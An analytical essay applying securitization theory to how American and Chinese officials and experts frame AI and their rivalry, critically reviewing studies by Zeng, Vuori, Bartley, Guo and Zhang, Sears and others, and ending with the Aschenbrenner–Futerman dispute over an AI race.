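# Securitization theory applied to artificial intelligence and the US–China rivalry

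## What securitization theory says and what a study must show

Securitization theory is an international relations theory about how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of survival, so urgent that a government may set aside its usual rules to deal with it. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver devised it in the late 1980s and developed it further with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde. Since the early 2020s, scholars have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly to how American and Chinese leaders, officials and experts speak of AI and of each other. Much of that speech is AI race framing, the claim that the United States and China are in a contest over AI that one of them must win. It is hard to establish whether such speech changes what governments do or merely accompanies it.

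Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. If a politician calls something a mortal danger and nobody accepts the claim, the issue has not been securitized.

### Security as an act of speech

In the 1980s many scholars wanted to widen the study of security beyond armies and wars. Buzan's *People, States and Fear* (1983) extended it to political, economic, ecological and societal dangers. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that this widening risked making the term too broad to distinguish anything. Almost anything can hurt people, so if security means freedom from harm, the word becomes "a synonym for everything that is politically good or desirable."

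Wæver's solution was to ask what people do when they call something a security problem. He borrowed from the philosophy of language the idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a bet or a promise does. He argued that when a representative of the state utters "security", they move an issue into a special area and claim a right to use whatever means will block the danger. In his phrase, "the utterance itself is the act." Speech act theorists also separate what a speaker does in saying something from what the speaker brings about by saying it. For example, a speaker gives a warning simply by saying it, but whether it persuades anyone depends on the hearers. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), puts this distinction near the centre of the theory.

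Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde joined the two lines of work in *Security* (1998), the founding text of the Copenhagen School. They kept the old, narrow meaning of security as survival but applied it to five sectors, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as military, environmental, economic, societal and political. A drought or a computer program can therefore become a security issue, but only if somebody presents it as a threat to survival.

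### The steps of the process

Securitization begins when a person or body, the securitizing actor, makes a securitizing move. A statement counts as a move if it presents something as an existential threat and asks for extraordinary measures, even if no one accepts it. The referent object is what the actor says is in danger and needs protection, such as a state, a regime, a way of life or humanity. Under Wæver's strict test, a threat to a state is existential only if failing to meet it would end the state's existence as a sovereign unit, making all other questions pointless. Extraordinary measures are actions that break or suspend the usual political rules and that the actor justifies by the threat. The audience is those whose acceptance the actor needs for the move to succeed.

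Wæver based the scheme on Cold War Europe, and the communist governments of the East show how its parts fit together. Their leaders treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the socialist order. That order was the referent object, and repression was the measure used to protect it. The audience that mattered was an inner circle of the ruling elite, which had to keep believing in the call to order. In 1989 the inner circle stopped believing, and nobody at the centre wanted to make the call any more. Wæver describes the collapse that followed as the failure of a speech act.

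An issue is politicized but not securitized when it is treated as ordinary policy, open to debate and to trade-offs with other goods. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) describe a scale, which Hansen quotes at length in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011). At one end, the state does not deal with an issue. In the middle, the issue is "part of public policy, requiring government decision and resource allocations". At the other end, it is handled outside the normal rules. A large AI budget that a legislature debates and passes belongs in the middle, even if its sponsors often mention China.

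Scholars disagree about when a securitizing move counts as a success. Vuori reports that some require only that the audience would support exceptional measures, while others require that the measures be carried out. He separates both standards from the question of whether the policy works. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the United States won wide international acceptance for its "war on terror", but the wars it then fought in Afghanistan and Iraq exposed the limits of its power.

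Wæver generally preferred desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. His slogan for it was "less security, more politics!" The preference came from détente, the easing of East–West tension in the 1970s and 1980s. Its Western advocates thought that removing some of the threats to the eastern governments would also remove those governments' excuse for repression. Wæver also worried more generally that those in power can use the word "security" to take control of an issue, and that the word evokes an enemy and a defence against it. That picture suits some problems badly, such as pollution, which is mostly unintentional.

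He did not think securitization was always wrong, but Hansen notes that the 1998 authors called desecuritization the preferred "long-range option." She also points out that nobody can desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement still frames the issue in terms of threats. People have to start discussing it as something else. For example, they could discuss Chinese AI models as a question of trade or data protection.

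### Later additions

Three later ideas recur in studies of AI. The first is a distinction between threat-based and risk-based securitization. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) adapt this distinction from earlier work. Threat-based securitization names a direct danger, usually an adversary, and calls for urgent exceptional action, such as secrecy or unconstrained executive power. Risk-based securitization points to conditions that could cause harm and calls for precaution and continuing management, for example by building in safety margins. The distinction is useful because many official documents on AI describe hazards and never mention an enemy. But risk-based texts need not invoke an existential threat or call for exceptional measures, so a scholar who counts them as securitization will find much more of it than the 1998 definition would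 allow.

Macrosecuritization is securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or humanity. Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the idea in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* because the Copenhagen School had concentrated on states and similar groups. It had done so partly because such groups easily cast each other as threats, and partly because it is hard to find an audience for an appeal on behalf of everyone. Yet some appeals on that scale succeed, and they can then organize and rank many smaller security claims beneath them. Vuori lists the four cases that Buzan and Wæver proposed: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. Warnings that AI could destroy humanity have the same form. Such large appeals often fail, and Nathan Sears later tried to explain why.

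The Paris School doubts that securitization should be studied through speech. Scholars such as Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans hold that police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts produce security through their daily routines and databases. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016), give the example of airport waiting zones, where confinement looks exceptional but rests on ordinary laws. They conclude that exceptional measures cannot be the test of securitization. For AI, this means that officials who license exports or write procurement rules might treat a foreign model as a danger years before any minister gives a speech about it. Hansen replies that such routines usually rest on earlier political approval. Where they do not, someone can publicize them, and politicians must then defend them or cut them back.

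### Two American statements

Two American texts from the summer of 2025 show what a reader can and cannot tell from words alone. In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, three senior advisers to President Trump, write that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race." The second text, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is the transcript of a hearing held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, described artificial general intelligence (AGI) there as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn."

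| Element | Action Plan | Krishnamoorthi |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | Three presidential advisers | A member of Congress |
| Referent object | American "global dominance", and the prosperity and security that should follow from it | "Us": Americans, or perhaps humanity |
| Existential threat | None stated; the danger is losing the race | Surveillance and suppression by AGI |
| Extraordinary measures | None in the introduction, which promises policy recommendations | None; he asks for ordinary bills |
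| Audience | Unclear: agencies, companies or voters | Congress, at least |
| Acceptance | Not in the text | Not in the text |

The Action Plan has the urgency of a securitizing move but does not present a threat to survival. It promises that the winner will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. A country that lost these would suffer, but it could still survive, and the introduction does not even name China as the opponent. Trump's epigraph calls technological dominance a "national security imperative," but this still does not meet Wæver's test, because dominance goes well beyond survival.

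Krishnamoorthi comes closer, because constant surveillance and suppression would plausibly end political life as Americans know it. But he could mean suppression by an AGI that the Chinese government controls or by AGI itself, and he had just played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a machine army. On the first reading, he speaks for a nation against a rival, while on the second, his words lean towards macrosecuritization.

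His remedies leave the question open. He and the committee's Republican chairman were introducing a bill to stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models, which fits a threat from a hostile state. He was also preparing a bill to require that AGI be safe and obey the law, and he wanted none released until it did, "whether it is American AI or Chinese AI," which is a risk-based precaution. Both bills would go through Congress in the usual way, so he combines a claim of existential threat with a request for normal legislation.

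Neither statement is a complete securitizing move under the 1998 definition, but a researcher who searched for phrases like "national security" would probably count both.

### Two objections

Critics have long complained that the Copenhagen School is vague about the audience. Thierry Balzacq made this criticism in 2005 and again later with Léonard and Ruzicka. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) states that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but the only evidence it requires is that the argument gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures defensible. It gives no way to measure resonance. One scholar has proposed treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance. This is convenient, but it is circular in a study of whether acceptance caused the policy.

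Defenders reply by distinguishing between different audiences. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers someone to act, and cite Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair never won the moral support of the public, but the formal support of Parliament was enough. This reply works well when there is a formal vote, as with an act of Congress. It helps less with an executive order, which a president can sign without a vote, and even less in a one-party state, where it is hard to say whose refusal would stop a measure.

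The other complaint is that the theory sets aside whether the threat is real. Realists in international relations think some dangers are objective. In their view, a scholar who studies how officials talk about Chinese military AI but not how good it is has left out the most likely reason for the talk. Vuori answers that threats "do not come with labels." Many things could endanger a state but only a few get emergency treatment, so danger alone cannot explain why those few do. Governments also sometimes act against threats they have not made speeches about, or make speeches and then do nothing. He does not deny that the reality of a threat may matter to a wider inquiry.

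This seems right to me as a defence of a method for analysing political speech, since one can trace how a claim won acceptance without first deciding whether it was true. It is a weaker defence of the preference for desecuritization. Anyone who recommends handling AI through ordinary politics assumes that ordinary politics can cope with it, and whether it can depends on how dangerous AI is. Rita Floyd, among others, has argued that desecuritization is not always the morally better choice.

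### Move, acceptance, measure

A study that claims securitization changed AI policy has to show three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A study must show that a securitizing move took place. The text alone is enough evidence if it presents an existential threat to an identifiable referent object and calls for exceptional action. A text that only expresses alarm about a competitor does not qualify.

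The researcher must name an audience in advance and show that it accepted the claim. Votes, opinion polls, or opponents who begin to argue in the same terms would all count as evidence. The policy itself would not, because that would be circular, as explained above.

A study must also show that a measure broke or suspended a usual rule, and that it followed because the audience accepted the threat. Showing that the measure came after the speech is a start, but governments restrict exports, subsidize industries and loosen regulations for many reasons, including commercial lobbying, and a policy already under way before the speech can be explained without it. Studying cases in which securitization failed would help. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka observe that scholars have mostly picked cases in which it succeeded, and it is impossible to tell from those alone what the speech contributed.

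## Studies of official Chinese texts on AI

Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics then at Lancaster University, made the main case that Beijing is securitizing AI. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), he examined official Chinese discourse on AI and argued that the central government presents it as a security matter to mobilize people at home. In his account, the government is the securitizing actor, and its audiences are local governments, market actors, intellectuals and the general public.

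Zeng gives three reasons why this language took hold: China's historical anxieties about technology, the regime's concern for its own security, and growing tension between great powers. He develops the argument in his 2022 book, *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*. According to Rogier Creemers's review, Zeng holds that the leadership invokes the "century of humiliation", the period before 1949 in which foreign powers repeatedly defeated and coerced China. Because that history connects technological weakness with conquest, invoking it can make an industrial target seem necessary for survival.

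Zeng describes Chinese AI strategy as largely bottom-up. Beijing issues general instructions, and local governments then write their own strategies together with companies, research institutions and technical experts. If the central government relies on people it does not closely direct, it has to persuade them to act, even in a one-party state, and talk of national danger is one way to do that.

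Zeng also thinks the strategy aims mainly at prosperity rather than geopolitical power, so its security language may have been only a way to present an industrial policy. The early record fits that reading fairly well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, marked by state planning, heavy investment and minimal regulation. These are ordinary tools of Chinese economic policy. In securitization theory's terms, AI was politicized in those years, even if officials also made securitizing moves.

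Zeng warned that security talk is useful for convincing people at home but could turn AI policy inward, harming both the industry and China's ambition to lead it. The evidence since then is mixed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes an estimate by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, that the United States leads by only six to nine months. Chinese developers have also embraced open-source models, which is not an inward-looking policy. Others told Axios that good benchmark scores do not show that China has solved its problems with computing power and infrastructure. American export controls contributed a good deal to those problems, so the problems support Zeng's warning only if Chinese security talk helped bring about the controls.

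### Persuasion in a one-party state

Most studies of securitization deal with liberal democracies, so critics can reasonably ask whether the theory fits a party that controls the press, faces no competitive elections and can change nearly any rule. Vuori (2008), in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation*, argued that it does, provided that scholars are more precise about who the audience is and what counts as "special politics". In his view, people in every society do things by speaking, but their aims in speaking about security differ.

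Vuori distinguishes five uses of securitization: putting an issue on the agenda, justifying planned government actions, deterring an opponent, controlling subordinates, and justifying past government actions. The right audience for each use is whoever can give the speaker what it requires. An authoritarian government still needs some of these things. It has to make its policies look legitimate and control lower-level officials, who pursue their own interests.

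*How to Do Security with Words* (Vuori, 2011) examines four cases: the start of the Cultural Revolution, the Tiananmen protests of 1976 and 1989, and the campaign against the Falun Gong spiritual movement. The cases suggest that persuasion can fail even at the top of the Party. In 1989 the leaders disagreed about whether to treat the student movement as a security threat. The Party condemned the 1976 protest as counter-revolutionary but later withdrew the label, and Vuori classes this outcome as a failure of the politics of securitization.

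Vuori's reply makes Zeng's account possible. Zeng's idea of mobilizing local governments is close to what Vuori calls control. The reply also has a drawback: Vuori found that Chinese leaders often used security speech for purposes other than justifying a break with normal rules, so a scholar who adopts his wider definition can find securitization in China without finding any extraordinary measures.

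It also remains hard to tell whether a Chinese audience has accepted a claim. Intellectuals are one of Zeng's four audiences, and some of them write in the government's terms. *A Reshaped World?*, an article by scholars at Huaqiao University that the Center for Strategic and International Studies translated, argues that leadership in AI will shape the global distribution of power. The government may have persuaded these scholars, or they may have reached the view independently or judged it safe to publish. Local governments' spending is better evidence of whether an audience has accepted a claim.

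### Central control since 2022

In *China's AI Development Trajectory* (2025), Adam Bartley argues that securitization has strengthened Beijing's hold over AI and "is proving effective". Many China scholars describe the country's politics as "fragmented authoritarianism", in which ministries and localities bargain over central policy and adapt it to serve their own interests. Bartley thinks this description still holds where growth and market incentives dominate, but he sees the Party imposing control from above in semiconductors, advanced computing and AI, so he calls the system a hybrid.

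He dates the change to 2022, when the leadership realized that the bottom-up approach was missing its targets. His main example is semiconductors, in which the government wanted China to be 70% self-sufficient by 2025, but estimates put the figure at 30% in 2024. In 2022 ministries promised to "systematically guide" localities in applying AI, and in July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly criticized local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries.

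Creemers had expected such a shift. He saw digital policy becoming more centralized and doubted how well Zeng's bottom-up account would last, though he found it convincing. He also thought it drew the contrast with top-down control too sharply, because central and local governments tend to respond to each other over time. The shift may still be smaller than Bartley suggests. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) concluded that Chinese AI policymaking is "highly contested and involves a variety of actors". Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, also reject the idea of a purely top-down system and describe central and local governments as taking a "subtle and collaborative approach".

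Bartley's evidence that central control has grown is better than his evidence that securitization caused it. He writes that Beijing "further securitised" parts of the AI sector by increasing its coordination of them. If coordination is itself securitization, it cannot also be an effect of securitization. He also says that planners took more control after American export bans had cut off supplies and local subsidies could not make up the loss. A government in that position would have had good reason to centralize chip development even if nobody had presented it as a matter of survival. The chip figures show a large shortfall, and he offers no later figures to show that central control has done better.

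Bartley describes the government's 2017 AI plan as dominated by "national competitiveness" and "national security", but says local officials read it as permission to compete with one another, within limits. He cites Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), who found that local governments put AI's economic potential ahead of the central government's security goals. If so, one of Zeng's four audiences largely did not change its behaviour in response to the securitizing move, and Beijing then took more control because persuasion had failed. Securitization theory expects the audience's acceptance to come first and make such measures possible.

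Scholars also disagree about when securitization began. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) dates the "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese science and technology policy from 2012, the year Xi became Party leader. That is ten years before Bartley's turning point, and the period since 2012 includes all of Carnegie's period of minimal regulation. The 2012 date seems to mark a change in the leadership's general outlook, whereas Bartley's marks a change in who runs AI policy.

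### The mirroring effect

Security talk meant for a domestic audience can also alarm foreigners. In Creemers's summary of the 2022 book, Zeng argues that China's securitization of AI had "mirroring effects abroad", as the United States and its allies began to treat their relationship with China, which trade had dominated, as a security problem. The resulting restrictions hurt private business and discouraged investors, entrepreneurs and skilled people from working in Chinese AI. On this account, Chinese rhetoric contributed to the export controls.

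Bartley's history makes the route plausible. The 2017 plan called for closer integration of civilian and military work on AI, and Western readers linked it to China's wider industrial and military programmes. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended "choke points" to slow Chinese progress. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

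Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that the American chatbot's success alarmed China. It suggested that China was losing ground in technological and strategic competition. It also raised fears for ideological and regime security, since millions of people might get political answers from a system the Party did not control. China responded by regulating generative AI to preserve domestic stability and by building up its own capabilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek's technical success then caused similar anxiety in the United States. By June 2026, Axios was reporting fears among American officials and lawmakers that China could use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions.

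Zeng calls this a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. A commentary in China-US Focus describes the same pattern in military AI, where one side sees the other's new deployments as pressure to catch up.

A security dilemma can arise without securitizing speech, however. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were products, and each would have worried the rival government even if no leader had spoken of survival. The 2017 plan is a better candidate for speech that provoked a reaction, but it was also a funded programme, and American officials may have been reacting to that. To show that Chinese statements caused the reaction, a scholar would have to find American officials who cited them and changed position because of them. It is also unclear which country started the dilemma, because Zeng describes great-power tension as both a cause and a result of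 Chinese security talk.

The two Chinese fears about ChatGPT also differ in how well they fit the theory. Losing ground to a competitor is not an existential threat, either here or in the White House's Action Plan. A danger to the Party's rule comes much closer to being one. But the Party has censored the media for decades, so extending controls to chatbots was routine in China, even if it would look restrictive elsewhere.

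### The words that appear near "safety"

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) uses statistics to compare which words appear near "safety" in official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China. The texts date from 2023–2025 and include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security".

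Their software moved a window of 15 tokens through each text, where a token is a word or a set phrase such as "high risk", and recorded which words fell inside the window together. Raw counts would favour words that are common everywhere. To correct for this, Guo and Zhang used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict:

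NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means that the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that neither ever appears without the other. If two words each appear in 10% of windows, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 2%, the score is ln 2 / −ln 0.02, or about 0.18.

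| Texts | Closest neighbours of "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) |
|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.517), security (0.319) |
| United States | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) |
| China | stability (0.242), evaluation or testing (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. In their reading, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. This account of China fits Zeng's emphasis on regime security.

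The American result is based on very little text. With a window of 15 tokens that moves one token at a time, a word that occurs once appears in 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows of the American texts, 14 of which also contain "safety", so the score of 0.383 apparently comes from a single sentence where the two words are adjacent. "Reliability" also seems to occur only once. "Harm" scores 0.18 but shares 147 windows with "safety", which is much stronger evidence and suggests that American texts connect safety with injury to people at least as much as with engineering. The Chinese figure is better supported, since "stability" occurs about nine times and nearly always near *anquan*.

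The lower Chinese score also does not mean a weaker association. The published counts imply that *anquan* appears in more than a third of all the Chinese windows, so it would appear near almost any word by chance. A word as rare as "stability" could score at most about 0.26 with *anquan*, even if every window containing "stability" also contained *anquan*. *Anquan* also means both "safety" and "security", but Guo and Zhang measured the neighbours of only one of these words in the American texts. Combining the two would have made the comparison fairer.

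The choice of documents shapes the American result too. Executive Order 14110 dealt largely with the safe use of AI, and words like "privacy", "education" and "employment" are prominent in the American network. Export-control rules, defence strategies and speeches about China would probably have put very different words near "security". This weakens Guo and Zhang's further claim that their findings undercut explanations based on great-power rivalry, since two governments that regulate chatbots under different concepts can still compete for the same chips.

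Word networks also omit most elements of securitization theory, including who was speaking to whom, whether anyone agreed, and whether the speaker asked for exceptional measures. Nor do they distinguish AI as a threat to security from AI as a tool for it. A Chinese scholar writing for the Marxism Research Network, for example, rejects treating AI mainly as a new threat and discusses how it can strengthen national security. Either view would put "AI" close to *anquan* in a word network. Reading the sentences would show which view a text takes but, as Vuori notes, would not show how the text affected its audience.

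### Humanity and common security

Chinese officials speak differently to foreign audiences. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai in July 2025, the Chinese government described AI as a potential public good for all humanity and called for international cooperation on its risks. It has repeatedly said that it does not seek an AI arms race. This language continues an older diplomatic vocabulary of "common security" and a "community of a shared future for humankind", which Vuori traces through Chinese statements on several global problems.

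Vuori calls such statements macropoliticization, which means keeping a global issue on the agenda without treating it as an emergency. China speaks on behalf of humanity in them, as in macrosecuritization, but it proposes cooperation and shared rules, which belong to ordinary diplomacy, and it emphasizes AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Vuori found a similar pattern with nuclear weapons. China opposes them and supports their abolition, but his search for Chinese arguments that they physically threaten humanity or civilization produced a "null result".

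He also found that in global security discourse, China mainly tries to desecuritize its relations with other great powers, partly to keep itself off their security agendas. This would explain why a government might sound alarmed about AI at home and reassuring abroad. If the mirroring effect is real, Beijing has a strong interest in calming foreigners whose fears lead to export controls. LeidenAsiaCentre likewise attributes China's international AI policy partly to worry about isolation and partly to a desire for global rules that suit its technological development.

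Zeng's argument concerns speech to domestic audiences, so the talk of humanity would count against it only if officials had adopted the same tone at home, where they seem to have kept a more nationalist one. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) finds that central directives since 2018 have stressed sovereignty over core technologies and original innovation, and that by 2025 the Party had tied artificial general intelligence to its goals for modernizing the country. Still, an appeal to technological sovereignty is a weaker claim than saying that survival is at stake.

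## Studies of American texts that present AI as a threat to the nation or to humanity

By 2019 scholars were already interpreting American AI policy as securitization. Du (2019), in *Confrontation or Dialogue?*, published in Taiwan's *Review of Global Politics*, examined six official documents from the Obama administration, Congress and the first Trump administration. The documents linked federal funding for technology to military and economic advantage, and that advantage to national security. They also urged other governments to join the United States in guarding against China, on the grounds that China was after everyone's technology.

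Du then asked whether allies accepted this. By early 2019 they had split over whether to let the Chinese company Huawei build their 5G phone networks. Australia and Japan excluded it, while Britain judged the risk manageable and Germany saw no proof of spying. Du concluded that no bloc with a shared view of the Chinese threat had formed, though Britain reversed its decision in 2020. Phone networks are also only a rough stand-in for AI.

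Du attributes the paper's main example of threat language to the White House's American AI Initiative, but the passages, in which the Pentagon accuses China and Russia of eroding American military advantages, come from a strategy it released a day later. Du notes elsewhere that the White House announcement did not mention China. The misattribution hides a difference between the White House and the Pentagon that became the main finding of later research.

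### Two vocabularies in 25 texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 speech acts from American government bodies, from technical organizations and experts, and from the press. They labeled passages using 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" or "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

The pairings support the division between threat-based and risk-based language. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "risk" 27 times and with "adversary" 18 times, although "risk" was more than four times as common as "adversary" in the texts.

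They illustrate the contrast with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it and the president, and with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023.

| Share of all codings in the document | Commission report | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |
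| Militarization divided by regulation | about 3.2 | about 0.08 |

The ratio is about 40 times higher in the commission's report. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute most of this difference to the institutions behind the texts. Security bodies have a mandate to look for adversaries, while civilian departments already have regulatory tools and tend to treat a danger as something they can administer.

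This is plausible, but the two documents also differ in subject and in kind. An executive order directs agencies, and this one directed many of them to write rules. A report by the Congressional Research Service, a civilian research office with no military mission, has a far higher share of "militarization", 43.7%. The report is about AI and national security, so the topic alone could explain the figure. A fairer test would compare one institution's texts on different subjects, such as the Biden White House's 2023 order and its October 2024 national security memorandum on AI.

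Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also considered whether the party in power matters, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the evidence inconclusive. Trump's 2019 order on AI has a section on protecting the American advantage, but his 2020 order on AI in federal agencies mostly treats security in terms of indirect consequences, as Biden's order does. There were also too few such passages to compare how often each code appeared. The texts they studied end in 2024, before Trump's second term.

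It is also unclear which commission report they coded. They cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019) and count 696 references to China. But the first 18 of its 96 pages use the word "China" only about 14 times, so the rest would have to mention China nearly nine times a page. The commission's final report of March 2021 fits the count much better because it has 756 pages, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain U.S. dominance*. If they coded that one, the contrast with Biden's order stands, but the party explanation is weaker because the report came out after Biden took office.

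The interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also shows that a text can refer often to adversaries and still propose ordinary policy. The Commission wrote that "the future of our national security and economy are at stake," but it proposed research funding, wider use of AI in defence and intelligence, recruitment, protection of American technology and cooperation with allies. It wanted any restrictions to be "narrowly tailored". Its list of threats included accidents with badly tested systems, regardless of who builds them.

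Conversely, officials may talk about risk in public while thinking mainly about a rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who recalled that Biden's senior officials always came back to China in private conversations about AI. Their aim was "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch." If that is accurate, the 2023 order is better evidence of how the White House chose to address agencies and companies than of what worried it most.

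The choice of texts also limits the study. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells picked them by hand, included government documents only if they explicitly dealt with AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and took press texts only from CNN and *The New York Times*. Such a sample can show that both vocabularies exist, but not how common they are. Even so, two of the 25 texts contained no security framing, one of them a 2024 speech on AI and development by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state.

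Politicians and executives can also invoke China without presenting it as a threat to survival. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023–2024 and finds that speakers presented American AI as an expression of national values, which it calls "AI nationalism". The head of one AI company warned senators against adopting regulations like China's, an argument about how to regulate that belongs to normal politics.

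He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed 62 academic publications and major policy documents and found three main criticisms of the race narrative: that it exaggerates Chinese capabilities, that American technology firms and defence contractors use it to resist regulation and win public money, and that it causes harm, for instance to research collaboration. The first criticism now looks weaker. One of their sources credits the United States with 61 notable models and China with 15, but that count predates DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and by 2026 David Sacks was estimating the American lead in months. The second has some support, since Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the national security commission, but people who benefit from warning of a threat can still be right about it. He and Heeks also cite Kerry McInerney, who argued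 in *Big Data & Society* in 2024 that the arms-race story draws on older anti-Asian racism and portrays China as a racially alien civilization. She compares it with American alarm about Japan in the 1980s, when anti-Asian violence rose. If she is right, part of the American audience already sees China as an enemy and needs little persuading.

### The nation or humanity

Humanity is the referent object in most of the expert texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded. The best known is a one-sentence statement from 2023, in which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The two researchers class it as threat-based macrosecuritization, although it asks for no particular measure. They class statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, as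 risk-based because these recommend research and international governance, though they also warn of existential danger.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, says in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the "free world" needs protection, particularly from China. A dispute over whether to treat the nation or humanity as the referent object (the thing to be protected) drew on the work of Nathan Sears.

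In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the Canadian international relations scholar Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to act against threats to everyone. He died in March 2023, soon after finishing it. He looked at ten cases: international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. According to the thesis abstract, reprinted in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he studied three in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

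Sears thinks the outcome depends on the great powers, because there is no world government to act for humanity. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger. One is that the technology threatens everyone, so states should restrain themselves together. The other is that a rival with the technology threatens the nation, so the nation must get ahead of that rival.

Sears names three things that affect which account prevails: the stability of the distribution of power, the influence and aims of the domestic groups promoting each account, and political leaders' beliefs about the threat. When fear of the rival outweighs fear of the common danger, each great power puts its own security first. In the 1940s, for example, the great powers came to see losing a nuclear arms race as worse than the danger that nuclear weapons posed to everyone.

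States cooperated more on the ozone hole and, to some extent, on biological weapons. Giving up the chemicals that destroyed ozone did not weaken any country's armed forces, and biological weapons added little for states that already had nuclear ones. These cases suggest a simpler explanation for the pattern. States may cooperate when a technology gives them little advantage over rivals and refuse when it gives them a lot, whether or not people describe it as a threat to humanity. If so, the way people talk about AI matters less than Sears suggests, and AI, with its many military uses, looks more like atomic energy than the ozone hole.

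His definition of failure is also a problem. He says macrosecuritization fails when a credible speaker warns of a threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do not do enough to reduce the danger. Failure therefore leaves people in danger by definition, but his case studies still have to show that national security thinking caused the weak response. The definition also combines whether states were persuaded with whether the danger was reduced. A government could ignore every appeal to humanity and still reduce the danger for selfish reasons, and it is unclear whether that should count as a failure.

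### Aschenbrenner and his critic

Aschenbrenner expects AI to start automating AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks this would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. He therefore wants the US government to run a national project, prevent the theft of its models and stay ahead of China.

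He argues for a lead partly on safety grounds. He believes researchers can find a way to make a superintelligence behave as intended, but may need extra months at the most dangerous moment. A country with a lead of one or two years could spend six months on this, while one with a lead of one or two months could not. On this view, an American lead would protect people everywhere.

Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk, used Sears's thesis to argue that Aschenbrenner's essay makes the world it describes more likely. By his count, the essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" seven times, but only one use clearly refers to AI endangering humanity, while three refer to the race with China. These counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasizes, but they do not refute him, since someone could want an American lead for humanity's sake.

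Futerman argues more convincingly that a government would find it hard to use its lead to proceed cautiously. The staff and political backers of a project that exists to win will still see a race when no rival is close. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and American leaders later worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. He also points out that if other nuclear powers believed superintelligence would defeat their deterrents, they might attack before anyone finished building it.

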